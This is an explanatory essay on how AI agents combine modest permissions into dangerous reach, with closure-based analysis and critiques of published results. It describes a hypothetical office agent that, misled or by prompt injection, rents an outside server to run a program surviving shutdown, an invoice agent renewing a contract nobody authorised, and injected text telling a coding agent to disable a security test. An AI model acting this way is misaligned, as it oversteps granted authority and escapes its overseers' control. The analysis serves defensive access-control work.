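# How AI agents gain dangerous capability from combinations of modest permissions

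## Agents, permissions and what a grant makes possible

An AI agent is an AI model, now almost always a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. A tool is a function that other software runs at the model's request, such as a web search, a database query, a payment or a shell command. The model writes the request, a surrounding program called the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next request. A permission is a standing authorisation to use a tool, an account, a data source or a sum of money.

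An agent can use its permissions together, so a reviewer who checks only whether each one is safe on its own can easily miss a dangerous combination. For example, an agent that may read a customer database and send email can email the database to a stranger.

The problem was milder with older software, because its developers fixed in advance what it would do. Earlier software agents had a predefined set of actions and worked in environments that programmers had modelled explicitly. A modern agent, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes it, turns a goal in ordinary language into a plan, selects tools by reading their descriptions, processes the results and revises the plan as it goes. Whoever grants a permission therefore does not know what the agent will use it for. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that two routes to the same goal can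 involve different resources and have different effects on the outside world, so permission for one route need not cover the other.

### How agents get their permissions

Agents receive many of their permissions one tool at a time. The Model Context Protocol (2026) is a standard that many organisations use to connect agents to tools and data. Its tools are "model-controlled", meaning that once someone has connected a tool, the model can find and invoke it without further prompting. The standard recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't prescribe how to ask for approval. The previous year's edition, Model Context Protocol (2025), also includes the principle that users must explicitly consent to data access.

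Approving one connection can allow an agent to take actions with quite different consequences. In a ticketing system, a single approval may let the agent search tickets, which is relatively minor, but also change records, send messages outside the company and administer the service. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, therefore recommends treating every tool integration as a grant of capability.

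Agents often get access to existing accounts through OAuth, which lets a person log in to a service and allow another program to use a defined part of the account, called its scope. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added "incremental scope consent", which lets a connection request more access later, when it is needed. Companies also widen access informally. Microsoft's security guidance of July 2026 describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job looks read-only. When the job expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, the team grants wider access than it intended and moves on.

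Skills are a newer way to extend what an agent can do. A skill is an installable package of instructions and code, sometimes with reference material. Installing one to teach the agent a procedure may also give it new programs to run. Whether a skill oversteps depends on the task, according to research summarised in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026). Models also cannot safely be left to choose permissions themselves. The same paper cites AuthBench, a study in which coding agents frequently omitted permissions they needed and included ones they did not, and ClawArena-Team, in which models that delegated work to subordinate agents tended to give them too much access to the workspace.

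### Deciding before the run and during it

A grant-time gate is the decision, made before an agent runs, about which permissions it receives. A run-time check is a decision about a single action or data transfer while the agent is working. Link, a consumer wallet from the payments company Stripe, uses both. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* explains that the person first connects the agent to the wallet through OAuth. The agent must then file a spend request for each purchase, which the person approves in an app or on the web before the agent receives a one-time card. The card can carry limits on amount, currency and merchant. Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when the agent may buy without asking. For purchases under such a limit, the person would make no further decisions after the grant-time gate.

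A run-time check can examine a concrete action, with a recipient, an amount or a file name, but it usually examines that action alone. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) uses the example of a scheduling assistant that reads a calendar, proposes meeting times and sends the proposal. Each step can pass its own check even when the sequence shares information that the task did not authorise the assistant to share. A reviewer who assesses permissions before the agent runs has no concrete action to judge, but can see the whole list and remove a permission from it.

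Both kinds of decision have to allow for prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that causes it to follow an outsider's instructions. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page or email as the same kind of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. OpenAI describes a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository, where a file contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. OpenAI considers telling the agent to ignore such text a weak defence, and says the repository's own rules should block the change. A reviewer at the gate therefore has to consider both what a well-meaning agent would do with its permissions and how anyone who can put text in front of the agent may be able to make some use of them.

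### An office assistant with four permissions

Suppose a small firm wants an agent to compare suppliers, arrange appointments, tidy spreadsheets and occasionally buy small items. The firm proposes giving it four permissions.

| Permission | What it allows | Why it looks modest |
|---|---|---|
| Web access | Opening public pages, filling in and sending forms | Anyone with a browser can do the same, and the assistant has no company logins |
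| A new mailbox of its own | Sending and receiving email at a fresh address | It contains no old mail and gives no access to colleagues' mail |
| Code execution | Writing and running programs in an isolated container | The container starts empty, and the firm can delete it without loss |
| A wallet holding 50 dollars | Paying online merchants up to the balance | The firm cannot lose more than 50 dollars from it |

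AgentMail, a San Francisco start-up, sells mailboxes for agents. The Next Web's *AgentMail raises $6M to give AI agents their own email inboxes* (2026) reports that a program can create one with a single request and no human involvement. Unless a human verifies the mailbox, it can send at most ten emails a day. Online services use an email address to identify a customer and to deliver the confirmation link that opens an account. The company's chief executive, Haakam Aujla, told TechCrunch that with an address, an agent "can now use essentially any software service that already exists". The sending limit would reassure a reviewer worried about spam, but it does little to stop an agent from opening accounts, which mostly requires receiving mail.

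The wallet's limit is also narrow, because it caps the money the firm can lose directly but doesn't restrict the effects of the purchase. Even the handling of ordinary errors is unsettled. Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear how PayBox, a wallet from the payments company MoonPay for users of AI assistants, would respond to mistaken or fraudulent purchases. Code execution, by contrast, is a general-purpose permission that can replace many narrower ones. What a code tool does depends on the program the agent writes, so a reviewer will find it harder to describe than a calendar tool.

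Suppose the assistant, by its own mistaken judgement or through prompt injection, sets out to rent a server. It finds a hosting company on the web, fills in the sign-up form and receives the confirmation link in its mailbox. It pays for the first month from its wallet, then uses code execution to write a program and upload it. The program now runs on a machine that the firm neither owns nor monitors, and it keeps running after the firm switches the assistant off. A hosting company that required a phone number or an identity document, rather than only an address and a card, might well stop the assistant at the form. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) identifies the ability to create cloud accounts and manage their credentials as something that lets an AI system allocate resources to itself or escalate its own privileges. The firm never granted that ability directly, but the assistant gained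 it by combining web access, a mailbox, a wallet and code execution.

### Permission and authority

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a computer security dissertation on how programs that may be hostile to one another can cooperate, distinguishes permission from authority. A program's permissions determine what actions it may perform on objects it can access directly. Its authority includes all the effects it may cause, either directly by permission or indirectly through permitted interactions with other programs.

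His example uses two programs, Alice and Bob, and the file in which a Unix system lists its user accounts. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob does not, but he has permission to talk to Alice, and Alice writes whatever text Bob asks her to into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file without permission to do so. That authority depends on both how the permissions are arranged and how Alice behaves, so inspecting Bob's permissions alone will not reveal it.

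In the office assistant's case, the hosting company plays Alice's role. It owns the servers and will set one up for anyone who submits the form and pays, and the assistant has permission to do both. A colleague who carries out any request received by email would play the same role.

A reviewer would like to know the assistant's authority in full, and Miller explains why that is hard. What a program will eventually have authority to do depends on how other programs behave, and nobody can compute that in general. What a reviewer can do is compute sets that are certainly large enough to contain it. The sets nest as follows:

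CP ⊆ EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

CP is the set of current permissions, and EA is the eventual authority. TA is a bound on EA based only on the arrangement of permissions, assuming that every program will do anything it can. BA is a tighter bound that also uses some knowledge of how particular programs behave. Checking CP is trivial but unsafe, because an effect missing from CP can still be present in EA. An effect missing from TA is certainly missing from EA, but TA is so large that a reviewer who relies on it will reject many harmless arrangements. Miller recommends BA, the smallest of these sets that is both safe and feasible to work out. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and their bounds in a small programming calculus.

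Miller was writing about programs inside computer systems, and the open internet is less orderly, but the same choice applies there. A gate that checks only the list of four permissions uses CP and will miss the rented server. If the reviewer instead assumes that every website and every recipient of an email will do whatever the assistant asks, the assistant's reach is practically unlimited and no agent with web access could pass. Any useful estimate lies between the two and requires facts about the world outside the agent, for example that some companies sell server time to anyone with an email address and a card.

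A grant can also look safer than the list of permissions suggests once we know how the programs involved behave. Programmers write small intermediary programs that pass on some requests and refuse others. Miller complained that earlier theorists ignored these programs and so declared feasible policies impossible. Link is one such intermediary, since the agent never handles the bank card itself. The old principle of least privilege, that each program should have only the access it needs, is ambiguous for the same reason. It could mean least permission or least authority, and Miller calls the difference enormous.

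*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured what permission settings make possible in three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode). For each of 13 settings, the study checked which of 599 security-relevant outcomes the system's rules left possible, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file. It also established how many participants (the working model, a human user, a reviewing model) each outcome required. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the main agent's ordinary file-editing tool but allows the same 537 outcomes as the regular Build mode, because the agent can still edit files through the shell. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell and allows 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in its other modes. The two Plan modes have the same name and stated purpose, but OpenCode's allows about seven times as many outcomes, mostly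 because it keeps one general-purpose permission, shell access. These counts don't measure how often an agent would do any of these things, and a different list of outcomes would produce different numbers.

### What the agent is able to do

Permissions and cooperative outsiders are of no use to an agent that cannot work out how to fill in the form. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, bring the agent's own ability into the account. They use the word affordances for the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to a system, internet access being the standard case, and they distinguish three sets of behaviours:

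- **Absolute capabilities** are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot sitting in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. A system that knows how to browse but has no internet connection lacks the contextual capability to browse.
- **Reachable capabilities** are the contextual ones together with whatever becomes possible through affordances the system could eventually obtain from where it stands. Their example is a model of GPT-4's generation that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to an online calculator.

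The office assistant's ability to write server software is an absolute capability. Running that software in its container is a contextual capability, and running it on a rented machine is a reachable one. The Next Web reports a similar case from AgentMail, which wrote that autonomous agents had begun finding it through web search and creating their own inboxes with no developer involved. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it gives no numbers. If it is right, web access alone was enough for some agents to acquire a mailbox, so a firm that granted web access but withheld a mailbox might have done little to stop its agent from getting one.

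Sharkey and colleagues treat a system's absolute capabilities and its affordances as independent, and argue that the need for auditing grows with either. A strong enough system might gain many capabilities from very few affordances. In their hypothetical example, a system that can communicate only through a terminal shared with researchers persuades them to give it internet access. The same four permissions can therefore be acceptable with one model and unacceptable with its successor. Their main recommendation is to audit every proposed change to a system's affordances. They also suggest guardrails that would require an advanced agent to ask a human before doing any of four things, three of which are on the office assistant's list: accessing the internet, using money, running code or starting new copies of itself.

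An agent's reach is everything it could bring about with its permissions, directly or through several steps. This definition combines Miller's point about the behaviour of others with Sharkey and colleagues' point about the agent's ability and the further affordances it can gain along the way.

### The invoice agent

OpenAI offers companies three terms for assessing a deployment. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with security controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the most serious thing the agent can complete before a person or system independent of the agent must make another decision. The reachable surface is close to an inventory, while the other two describe results, so they are more useful for deciding whether a deployment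 should proceed.

The maximum completed effect also depends on run-time checks in a way that reach does not. Chen and colleagues found that Codex reaches 599 outcomes in its Full Access mode and 597 in its approval-based modes. But in the approval-based modes, 279 of those outcomes need a second participant, either the user or a reviewing model, while in Full Access the working model can produce all of them alone.

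An approval step limits only the action it covers. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent can't send one unchecked, but it has already read the sensitive records and may have another permitted way to disclose them. The approver also needs to know what the action is for. A request to pay a well-known hosting company eight dollars looks trivial to someone who sees only the name and the price, so OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it touches and its destination.

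The guide's main example is an invented agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Invoice processing depends on the service, so the agent tries to renew it. If the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, every component lets the payment through. But renewing means signing a contract with legal consequences, which nobody at the firm authorised. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and take it to a manager. Conventional software would stop because renewal lies outside its rules. The agent may infer, correctly in a sense, that renewing helps with its task.

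No outsider attacked this agent, and the vendor list and payment limit both worked as designed, but neither control covered contracts. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between what an agent is technically able to do, its assigned role, and the authority its principal has given it. For example, an agent with the role of research analyst may be able to construct a stock order that it has no authority to place. OpenAI's remedy for the invoice agent is to tie its authority to the task and require separate approval for new commitments. This works at run time if someone has already classified a renewal as a new commitment. A reviewer could have identified the risk before deployment by asking what was the most serious action the agent could complete alone.

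Companies that sell agents and agent platforms already advise customers to review permissions jointly. OpenAI recommends reviewing each capability "alone and in combination". Microsoft warns that when an agent has access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, each integration may look low-risk while the combination lets the agent take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. This advice is hard to follow because the number of combinations grows quickly. Four permissions make eleven combinations of two or more, and twenty make over a million. Reviewing permissions singly, for instance by giving each tool its own risk rating, takes far less work and would be the obvious choice if it were good enough. Can a reviewer assess permissions one at a time and still know what the agent will be able to bring about? If not, what should the gate do instead?

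## When a set of permissions is more dangerous than its members

To find out what a set of permissions makes possible, a reviewer can write down which capabilities combine to give which others, and then apply those statements until nothing new appears. Each such statement is a composition rule. Two of them describe how the office assistant came to rent a server:

1. Web access + mailbox → an account at a hosting company
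2. Hosting account + money + code execution → a program running on a machine the firm does not control

The capabilities to the left of the arrow are the rule's conditions, and the one to the right is its result. The firm never granted the hosting account, but it is the result of rule 1 and a condition of rule 2. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes the general case, in which a tool's description can stay the same while a call through that tool creates an account, a credential or a machine with its own authority.

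The closure of a set of permissions is the set plus everything the rules add to it, directly or through several steps. It is the kind of bound Miller recommended, because it assumes that the agent will make every combination it can. The rules encode what the reviewer knows about outsiders.

A set of permissions is dangerous if its closure contains an outcome that the firm has forbidden, and safe otherwise. Here, the forbidden outcome is the program on an outside machine. A dangerous set is minimal if removing any one of its members makes it safe.

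### Computing the closure

The simplest method is to read through the list of rules again and again, adding results as their conditions are met, until a full reading adds nothing. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a quicker version that looks at each condition only once:

1. Give every rule a counter, set to the number of its conditions.
2. Put the granted permissions in a queue.
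3. Take one capability from the queue and subtract one from the counter of every rule that has it as a condition.
4. If a counter reaches zero, the agent has everything that rule needs, so add its result to the queue unless it has been there before.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the queue is empty. Everything that has passed through it is the closure.

For the office assistant, the calculation takes six rounds.

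| Taken from the queue | Rule 1 still needs | Rule 2 still needs | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 3 | The four permissions |
| Web access | 1 | 3 | |
| Mailbox | 0 | 3 | Hosting account |
| Code execution | 0 | 2 | |
| Money | 0 | 1 | |
| Hosting account | 0 | 0 | Program on an outside machine |
| Program on an outside machine | 0 | 0 | |

The closure contains six capabilities, one of them forbidden, so the set of four permissions is dangerous. The order in which the permissions are taken doesn't change the closure, because capabilities are never removed from it. With n capabilities and m rules of at most k conditions each, the work grows in proportion to n + mk, so a program can handle many thousands of rules. If the program also records which rule added each capability, the reviewer can read the chain of steps and judge whether it is realistic.

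None of this needs special software. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) shows that computing a closure is equivalent to running a program in the simplest fragment of Datalog, a database query language with decades of theory behind it.

### Fifteen safe subsets and one dangerous one

Remove any one of the four permissions and the assistant gets stuck:

- Without the wallet, it can open a hosting account but cannot pay for a server.
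- Without code execution, it can open the account and pay, but it has no program to run there.
- Without the mailbox, it never receives the confirmation link, so it has no account.
- Without web access, it cannot reach the sign-up form.

All four triples are therefore safe. The six pairs, the four single permissions and the empty set are safe too, because each is contained in a triple and removing permissions never enlarges a closure. So 15 of the 16 subsets are safe. Only the full set is dangerous, which makes it a minimal dangerous set.

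Splitting the permissions between two assistants doesn't remove the danger if the assistants can work together. The four permissions can be split in seven ways that give each assistant at least one, and in every case each assistant is safe on its own. *Safety as Computation* (2026), which uses the same framework, shows that there are at least 2^(k−1) − 1 such splits for a forbidden result with k conditions.

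Now suppose the hosting company introduces a free tier, which adds a third rule:

3. Hosting account + code execution → a program running on a machine the firm does not control

After the hosting company's announcement, web access, a mailbox and code execution are enough to make the assistant dangerous. The full set of four permissions is still dangerous but no longer minimal, because the wallet is no longer needed. Under the first two rules, a firm could have made the assistant safe by refusing it the wallet. That no longer works, and an agent that already holds the other three permissions becomes dangerous even though nobody has changed its permissions. The affected agents are easy to find, because a new rule changes a closure only if that closure already contains all of the rule's conditions.

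AgentMail reports that autonomous agents can find its service and create their own inboxes. If so, an agent with web access can get a mailbox without any other permission. Adding this as a fourth rule shrinks the smallest dangerous set from four permissions to two, web access and code execution. The only changes are in what outside companies offer and what the reviewer knows about it.

A verdict of "safe" is therefore only as reliable as the list of rules behind it. A verdict of "dangerous" can also be wrong, because the closure treats every capability as if it never runs out. Spera points out that this differs from Petri nets, a way of modelling processes in which each event uses up its inputs. Suppose two rules each require a separate 40-dollar purchase. The closure will contain both results, even though a wallet with 50 dollars can pay for only one.

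Spera also proposes listing near misses, which are rules that lack just one condition. Under the first two rules, an agent with web access, a mailbox and code execution lacks only money to complete rule 2, so the reviewer can mark the wallet as a permission not to add later. But the list would be empty for an agent with only code execution, because each rule still lacks two conditions, even though three more approvals would complete both.

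### When checking permissions singly gives the right answer

Isolated review means assessing a permission without regard to what else the agent holds. An ideal isolated reviewer knows every rule, computes the closure of each permission by itself, and approves a set if all its members pass. Assuming that an agent with no permissions can do nothing forbidden, this reviewer judges every possible set correctly if and only if every minimal dangerous set has exactly one member.

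Suppose first that every minimal dangerous set has one member. Any dangerous set can be reduced to a minimal one by removing members one at a time for as long as what remains is still dangerous. By assumption, that minimal set is a single permission. This permission fails its own check, so the reviewer rejects the original set. The reviewer also never rejects a safe set, because any set containing a permission that is dangerous alone is itself dangerous.

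Suppose instead that some minimal dangerous set has two or more members. Because the set is minimal, each member is safe on its own, so each passes its check and the reviewer approves a dangerous set. The office assistant's four permissions are an example.

The same argument applies to a reviewer who checks every permission and every pair. That reviewer is always right if and only if no minimal dangerous set has more than two members. Under rules 1 and 2, checking every pair and every triple would have found no danger in the office assistant's permissions.

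*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports "irreducible 3-way failures" in real agent harnesses, where three components together produced unsafe behaviour even though each component and each pair was safe. A diagram that links components two at a time cannot represent such a failure, because every link in it would be safe. The study instead uses a hypergraph, in which one link can join any number of components.

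Isolated review works when every rule has a single condition, because if a set of permissions can reach something, one of its members can reach it alone. When rules have several conditions, isolated review can fail, but it doesn't always. For example, if web access yields a mailbox, web access alone satisfies both of rule 1's conditions.

A reviewer with a list of rules can test whether isolated review would be reliable for a whole catalogue of permissions. The reviewer first computes the closure of each permission alone and sets aside any that are dangerous, then computes the closure of all the others together. If that closure is safe, every selection from those permissions is safe too, and isolated review is reliable. Otherwise, isolated review would approve the full set of remaining permissions even though together they are dangerous. A catalogue of 20 permissions needs at most 21 closure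 computations.

Anyone who has the rules can compute the closure of the proposed set and skip the isolated checks. The condition is more useful for judging organisations that rate tools one at a time and have no rules. Their ratings are sufficient only if no forbidden outcome requires two permissions that are each harmless alone. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* gives an everyday policy that breaks this condition, under which an agent may hold either a capability to read sensitive data or a capability to publish externally, but not both. Each capability is allowed on its own, so no rating of either one can express the ban.

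### Spera's theorem and two claims that fail

The main theorem of *Safety is Non-Compositional* is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is dangerous. Spera proves this with three capabilities, u, v and f, where f is forbidden and the only rule is that u and v together give an agent f. An agent with only u or only v cannot reach f, but an agent with both can. No smaller example exists, and every example needs at least one rule with more than one condition.

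Spera presents this as the first formal proof of the result for systems that compose capabilities. The theorem is correct, but it is close to a restatement of what a rule with two conditions means, and in the Datalog paper Spera traces it to a general property of any system with such rules. Its practical importance depends on how common such rules are. Spera found joint dependencies in 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use runs, but those runs involved ordinary tasks rather than harmful ones. The theorem does show that more careful testing of individual tools cannot detect the danger, since u and v each pass any accurate test of what they can do alone.

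Two further claims in the March 2026 paper are false, and both bear on how a reviewer would use the theory.

The first concerns how much each permission adds. Spera defines the gain of a group of permissions as the number of capabilities it adds to the closure, counting the permissions themselves, and claims that this gain is submodular. A submodular quantity has diminishing returns, so a permission never adds more to a set than it would have added to part of that set. The paper's own three-capability example is a counterexample. Starting from nothing, u and v each add one capability (themselves), but together they add three (u, v and f). Once the agent has u, adding v therefore gains two capabilities instead of one, which is an increasing return. The office assistant shows the same pattern, with a gain of one for each permission alone and six for all four together.

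The proof is wrong because it applies a theorem about rank to the size of a closure. Rank is a different quantity, which has diminishing returns in a much narrower class of structures called matroids. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the paper's main result, because if returns always diminished, two permissions whose closures did not overlap could never produce anything new together. Returns do not always increase either, since a second mailbox adds very little to the first.

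Spera uses the claim to justify a shortcut. If returns diminished, someone limited to a few permissions could repeatedly pick whichever added the most at that point and be sure of at least 63% of the best possible gain. Without diminishing returns, that guarantee doesn't hold. Suppose two permissions unlock 100 further capabilities together but none separately, while each of two decoys unlocks one by itself. With a limit of two permissions, the shortcut picks the decoys and gains four capabilities, counting the permissions themselves, instead of 102. A reviewer who looked for the riskiest permissions by ranking what each adds alone would make the same mistake. *Unsafe Only in Combination*, a study of tool-using agents, assumes the opposite of diminishing returns for the well-known trio of untrusted text, private data and a channel to the outside. It treats their joint risk as superadditive,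 or greater than the sum of the separate risks.

The second false claim is Spera's statement that deciding whether a given set is a minimal dangerous set is coNP-complete. Nobody knows a fast method for any coNP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, but this problem has an easy one. A set is a minimal dangerous set if its closure contains something forbidden and the closure no longer does when any one member is left out. Leaving out one member at a time is enough, because removing more members can't add anything to the closure. A set of k members takes k + 1 closure computations, so the office assistant takes five: one for the full set and one for each triple. If the problem were coNP-complete, this procedure would prove that P equals NP, settling the most famous open question in computer science.

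Spera mentions all of these checks as ways to prove that a set does not qualify, but does not conclude that a computer can run every one of them. The supposed hardness comes from a related problem, which is to test whether a given transversal (a selection that includes at least one member of each of several groups) is minimal. Spera takes it as known that this test is coNP-complete, but it is also easy, because a computer can run every check it requires.

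Both errors remain in the second version of the paper. The Datalog paper repeats the one about coNP-completeness, and *Safety as Computation* repeats the one about diminishing returns. Neither affects the closure algorithm or the main theorem.

### What is hard to compute and what is easy

There can be too many minimal dangerous sets to list. Suppose a forbidden outcome requires ten things, such as an address, a means of payment and somewhere to run a program. Either of two permissions can supply each one, so there are 20 permissions in all. A minimal dangerous set contains exactly one permission from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such sets. Every group of nine or fewer permissions is safe, so a reviewer who started with single permissions and moved on to larger groups would have to clear all 431,909 of these groups before finding a dangerous one.

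Checking one proposed set is still quick. The example needs only 21 rules: 20 that each link a permission to a need, and one that links the ten needs to the outcome. Together the rules have 30 conditions, so computing a closure takes at most 30 subtractions. Spera suggests computing the minimal dangerous sets once, in advance, and comparing each new group of agents against that list. This works because a set is dangerous exactly when it contains a minimal dangerous set. But in this example the list would have 1,024 entries of ten permissions each, and searching it would take longer than computing the closure.

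Preventing the outcome is also easier than it might seem from the number of combinations, because refusing both permissions for any one of the ten needs blocks all 1,024 sets.

Finding the smallest dangerous set is hard in a different way. If a single permission in the example could meet several needs, the smallest dangerous set would be the smallest group of permissions that meets all ten. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would also provide fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast solution. A reviewer who wants a guarantee such as "no group of fewer than five permissions is dangerous" may run into this difficulty. A computer can try every subset of 20 permissions but not of 100, so with 100 the reviewer would have to rely on methods that work well on typical cases.

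Most decisions at a gate concern one agent and one proposed list of permissions. A single closure computation is enough for these, without finding the smallest dangerous set or listing all the dangerous sets.

### Earlier results on the same question

In 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman took up a version of this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They represented a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object that a subject may act on, and rights such as "read" in the cells. Commands change the table if certain rights are present. Langweg, in *HRU Harrison Ruzzo Ullman Model*, lists the six elementary operations that make up commands: adding or deleting a right, creating or deleting a subject, and creating or deleting an object. The safety question is whether a subject can ever acquire a particular right to an object.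 Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

*The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005) outlines their proof, which makes the table imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each subject stands for one cell of the machine's tape, the rights record what is written there, and each command reproduces one kind of step. Creating a subject lengthens the tape. When the machine halts, a command enters the forbidden right into the table. Anyone who could always predict whether the right will appear could therefore predict whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible.

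Closures avoid this problem because the list of capabilities is fixed in advance, not just because capabilities never disappear. Purdue University's lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that the safety question remains undecidable even in the monotonic case, where commands only add. This is because commands can keep creating new subjects and objects without limit. The office assistant's rules leave out that possibility. A program on a rented server could keep opening accounts and renting more servers indefinitely, but the rules treat all of this as one capability. This simplification does no harm here because the firm forbids the first such program and doesn't need to know what would follow.

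Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper. One was a faulty step in the proof about a simpler class of systems, in which each command performs only one operation. Harrison and colleagues had assumed that such systems could be treated as monotonic. Tripunitara and Li supplied a corrected proof.

Restricting the commands can make safety easy to decide. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* contrasts the undecidability result with the take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year and in which the time needed to decide safety is proportional to the size of the system. The model represents subjects and objects as points in a graph and rights as arrows between them. A subject with the "take" right over another point can take any right that point has, and a subject with the "grant" right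 over another point can give it any of its own rights. Subjects can also create new points, so creation alone does not make safety undecidable. The model is tractable because its few rules are fixed and the safety question reduces to looking for certain paths in the graph. Harrison and colleagues, by contrast, let the system's designer write any commands.

Access-control systems in current use can fall between these extremes. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, studied next-generation access control, in which rights follow from attributes of users and resources. They found the safety problem coNP-complete under mild assumptions, and gave an algorithm that does much better than brute force under further realistic ones. Mutually exclusive attributes, where having one rules out having another, came close to the worst case. A closure is easy to compute when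 a program can just keep adding results, but with such exclusions, gaining one capability can make the agent lose another, so the program has to explore the alternatives.

In the late 1980s Daryl McCullough showed that connecting secure systems can also break a guarantee of secrecy. Suppose two systems each handle secret messages and generate extra ones at random. At the end, each announces publicly whether it has handled an odd or an even number. While the systems are separate, neither announcement reveals whether anyone outside sent a secret message, because the random ones could account for either answer. But suppose they are connected so that each receives the messages the other generates, and only the first also receives messages from outside. Both count the same traffic between them, so if one announces "odd" and the other "even", an observer knows that the first system has received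 something from outside. McCullough then defined a stricter property, restrictiveness, which still holds when systems that have it are connected. A property like this also rules out some systems that would have caused no harm.

The question is again undecidable for agents that write their own programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm means predicting whether the first program finishes, so no method can do it for every agent. Limits on memory and running time make the question decidable, but it remains PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. These results rule out a universal method, but a particular, simple agent might still be shown to be safe.

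Franco and Gershenson also show why a list of approved tools gives little protection once it includes an interpreter, a tool that runs whatever program it receives. An agent can request only approved tools and still run a dangerous program, because the program reaches the interpreter as data.

A reviewer can still compute a closure for such an agent without knowing which program it will write, but the rules have to allow for every program it could write. For the office assistant, the reviewer has to find out whether the container that runs its programs can connect to the internet. If it can, a program can open pages and submit forms, so code execution yields web access. Under rules 1 and 2, the mailbox, the wallet and code execution are then enough to put a program on an outside machine. A firm that had refused the assistant web access as a precaution would still have approved a dangerous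 set.

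## What reviewing permissions one at a time can and cannot show

Most organisations that review an agent's permissions have a way to assess each one separately. OpenAI's 2025 guide for developers, *A practical guide to building agents*, advises rating each tool's risk as low, medium or high, based on factors such as whether the tool can write or only read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Developers then use the ratings at run time, for instance to pause the agent before it uses a high-risk tool or to pass the decision to a person. The guide doesn't present the ratings as a test of whether an agent should have a whole set of tools, but a firm with no other measure could easily use them that way.

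With account scopes, people approve access one service at a time. A person who connects an agent to a mail account one week and a payment account the next makes two decisions, each about one account. Skills are usually reviewed one package at a time, with a scanner checking for malicious code before anyone installs the package. OpenAI's 2026 enterprise guide says scanning can help but doesn't replace knowing where a skill came from or enforcing limits while it runs.

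Consumer products often ask users to approve single actions, which are smaller units than permissions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. All except ChatGPT's agent mode relied at least partly on asking the user to approve actions. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission setting covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve any in advance. In agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, they could not set permissions for the browser.

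### Rating the office assistant

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) gives a more exact rubric than OpenAI's. A tool is low-risk if it only reads or its effects stay within the agent's own working state. It is medium-risk if it makes reversible changes to the user's data, and high-risk if its effects are irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfer something of value. OpenAI gives no formula for combining its factors, so the middle column below shows one reasonable reading.

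| Permission | OpenAI's factors | Iyer and Suresh Babu's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Web access | Medium: it can submit forms, but it needs no company account | High: outsiders see a submitted form |
| Mailbox | Medium: nobody can recall a sent email, but the account is new and empty | High: sending email is one of the rubric's own examples |
| Code execution | Low: the firm can delete the container without loss | Low: the effects stay inside the container |
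| Wallet | Medium or high: payments are hard to reverse, but the loss cannot exceed 50 dollars | High: it transfers money |

Neither set of ratings shows that the assistant can rent a server. Code execution gets the lowest rating in both columns, even though the assistant needs it to rent the server. If a firm responded to the mailbox's high rating by making the mailbox receive-only, the rating would fall, but the assistant could still rent the server.

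Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that a tool can be harmless alone but dangerous when combined with others, and that their ratings do not capture this. When two annotators disagreed about a tool, they chose the higher rating. That is sensible for a single tool, but raising all four ratings would still not reveal the danger of combining the tools.

### The argument against isolated review

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

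1. A grant-time gate should bound what the agent can bring about.
2. Some harms require several permissions together.
3. A reviewer who ignores an agent's other permissions cannot see what they make possible jointly.
4. Therefore, isolated review cannot bound what the agent can bring about.

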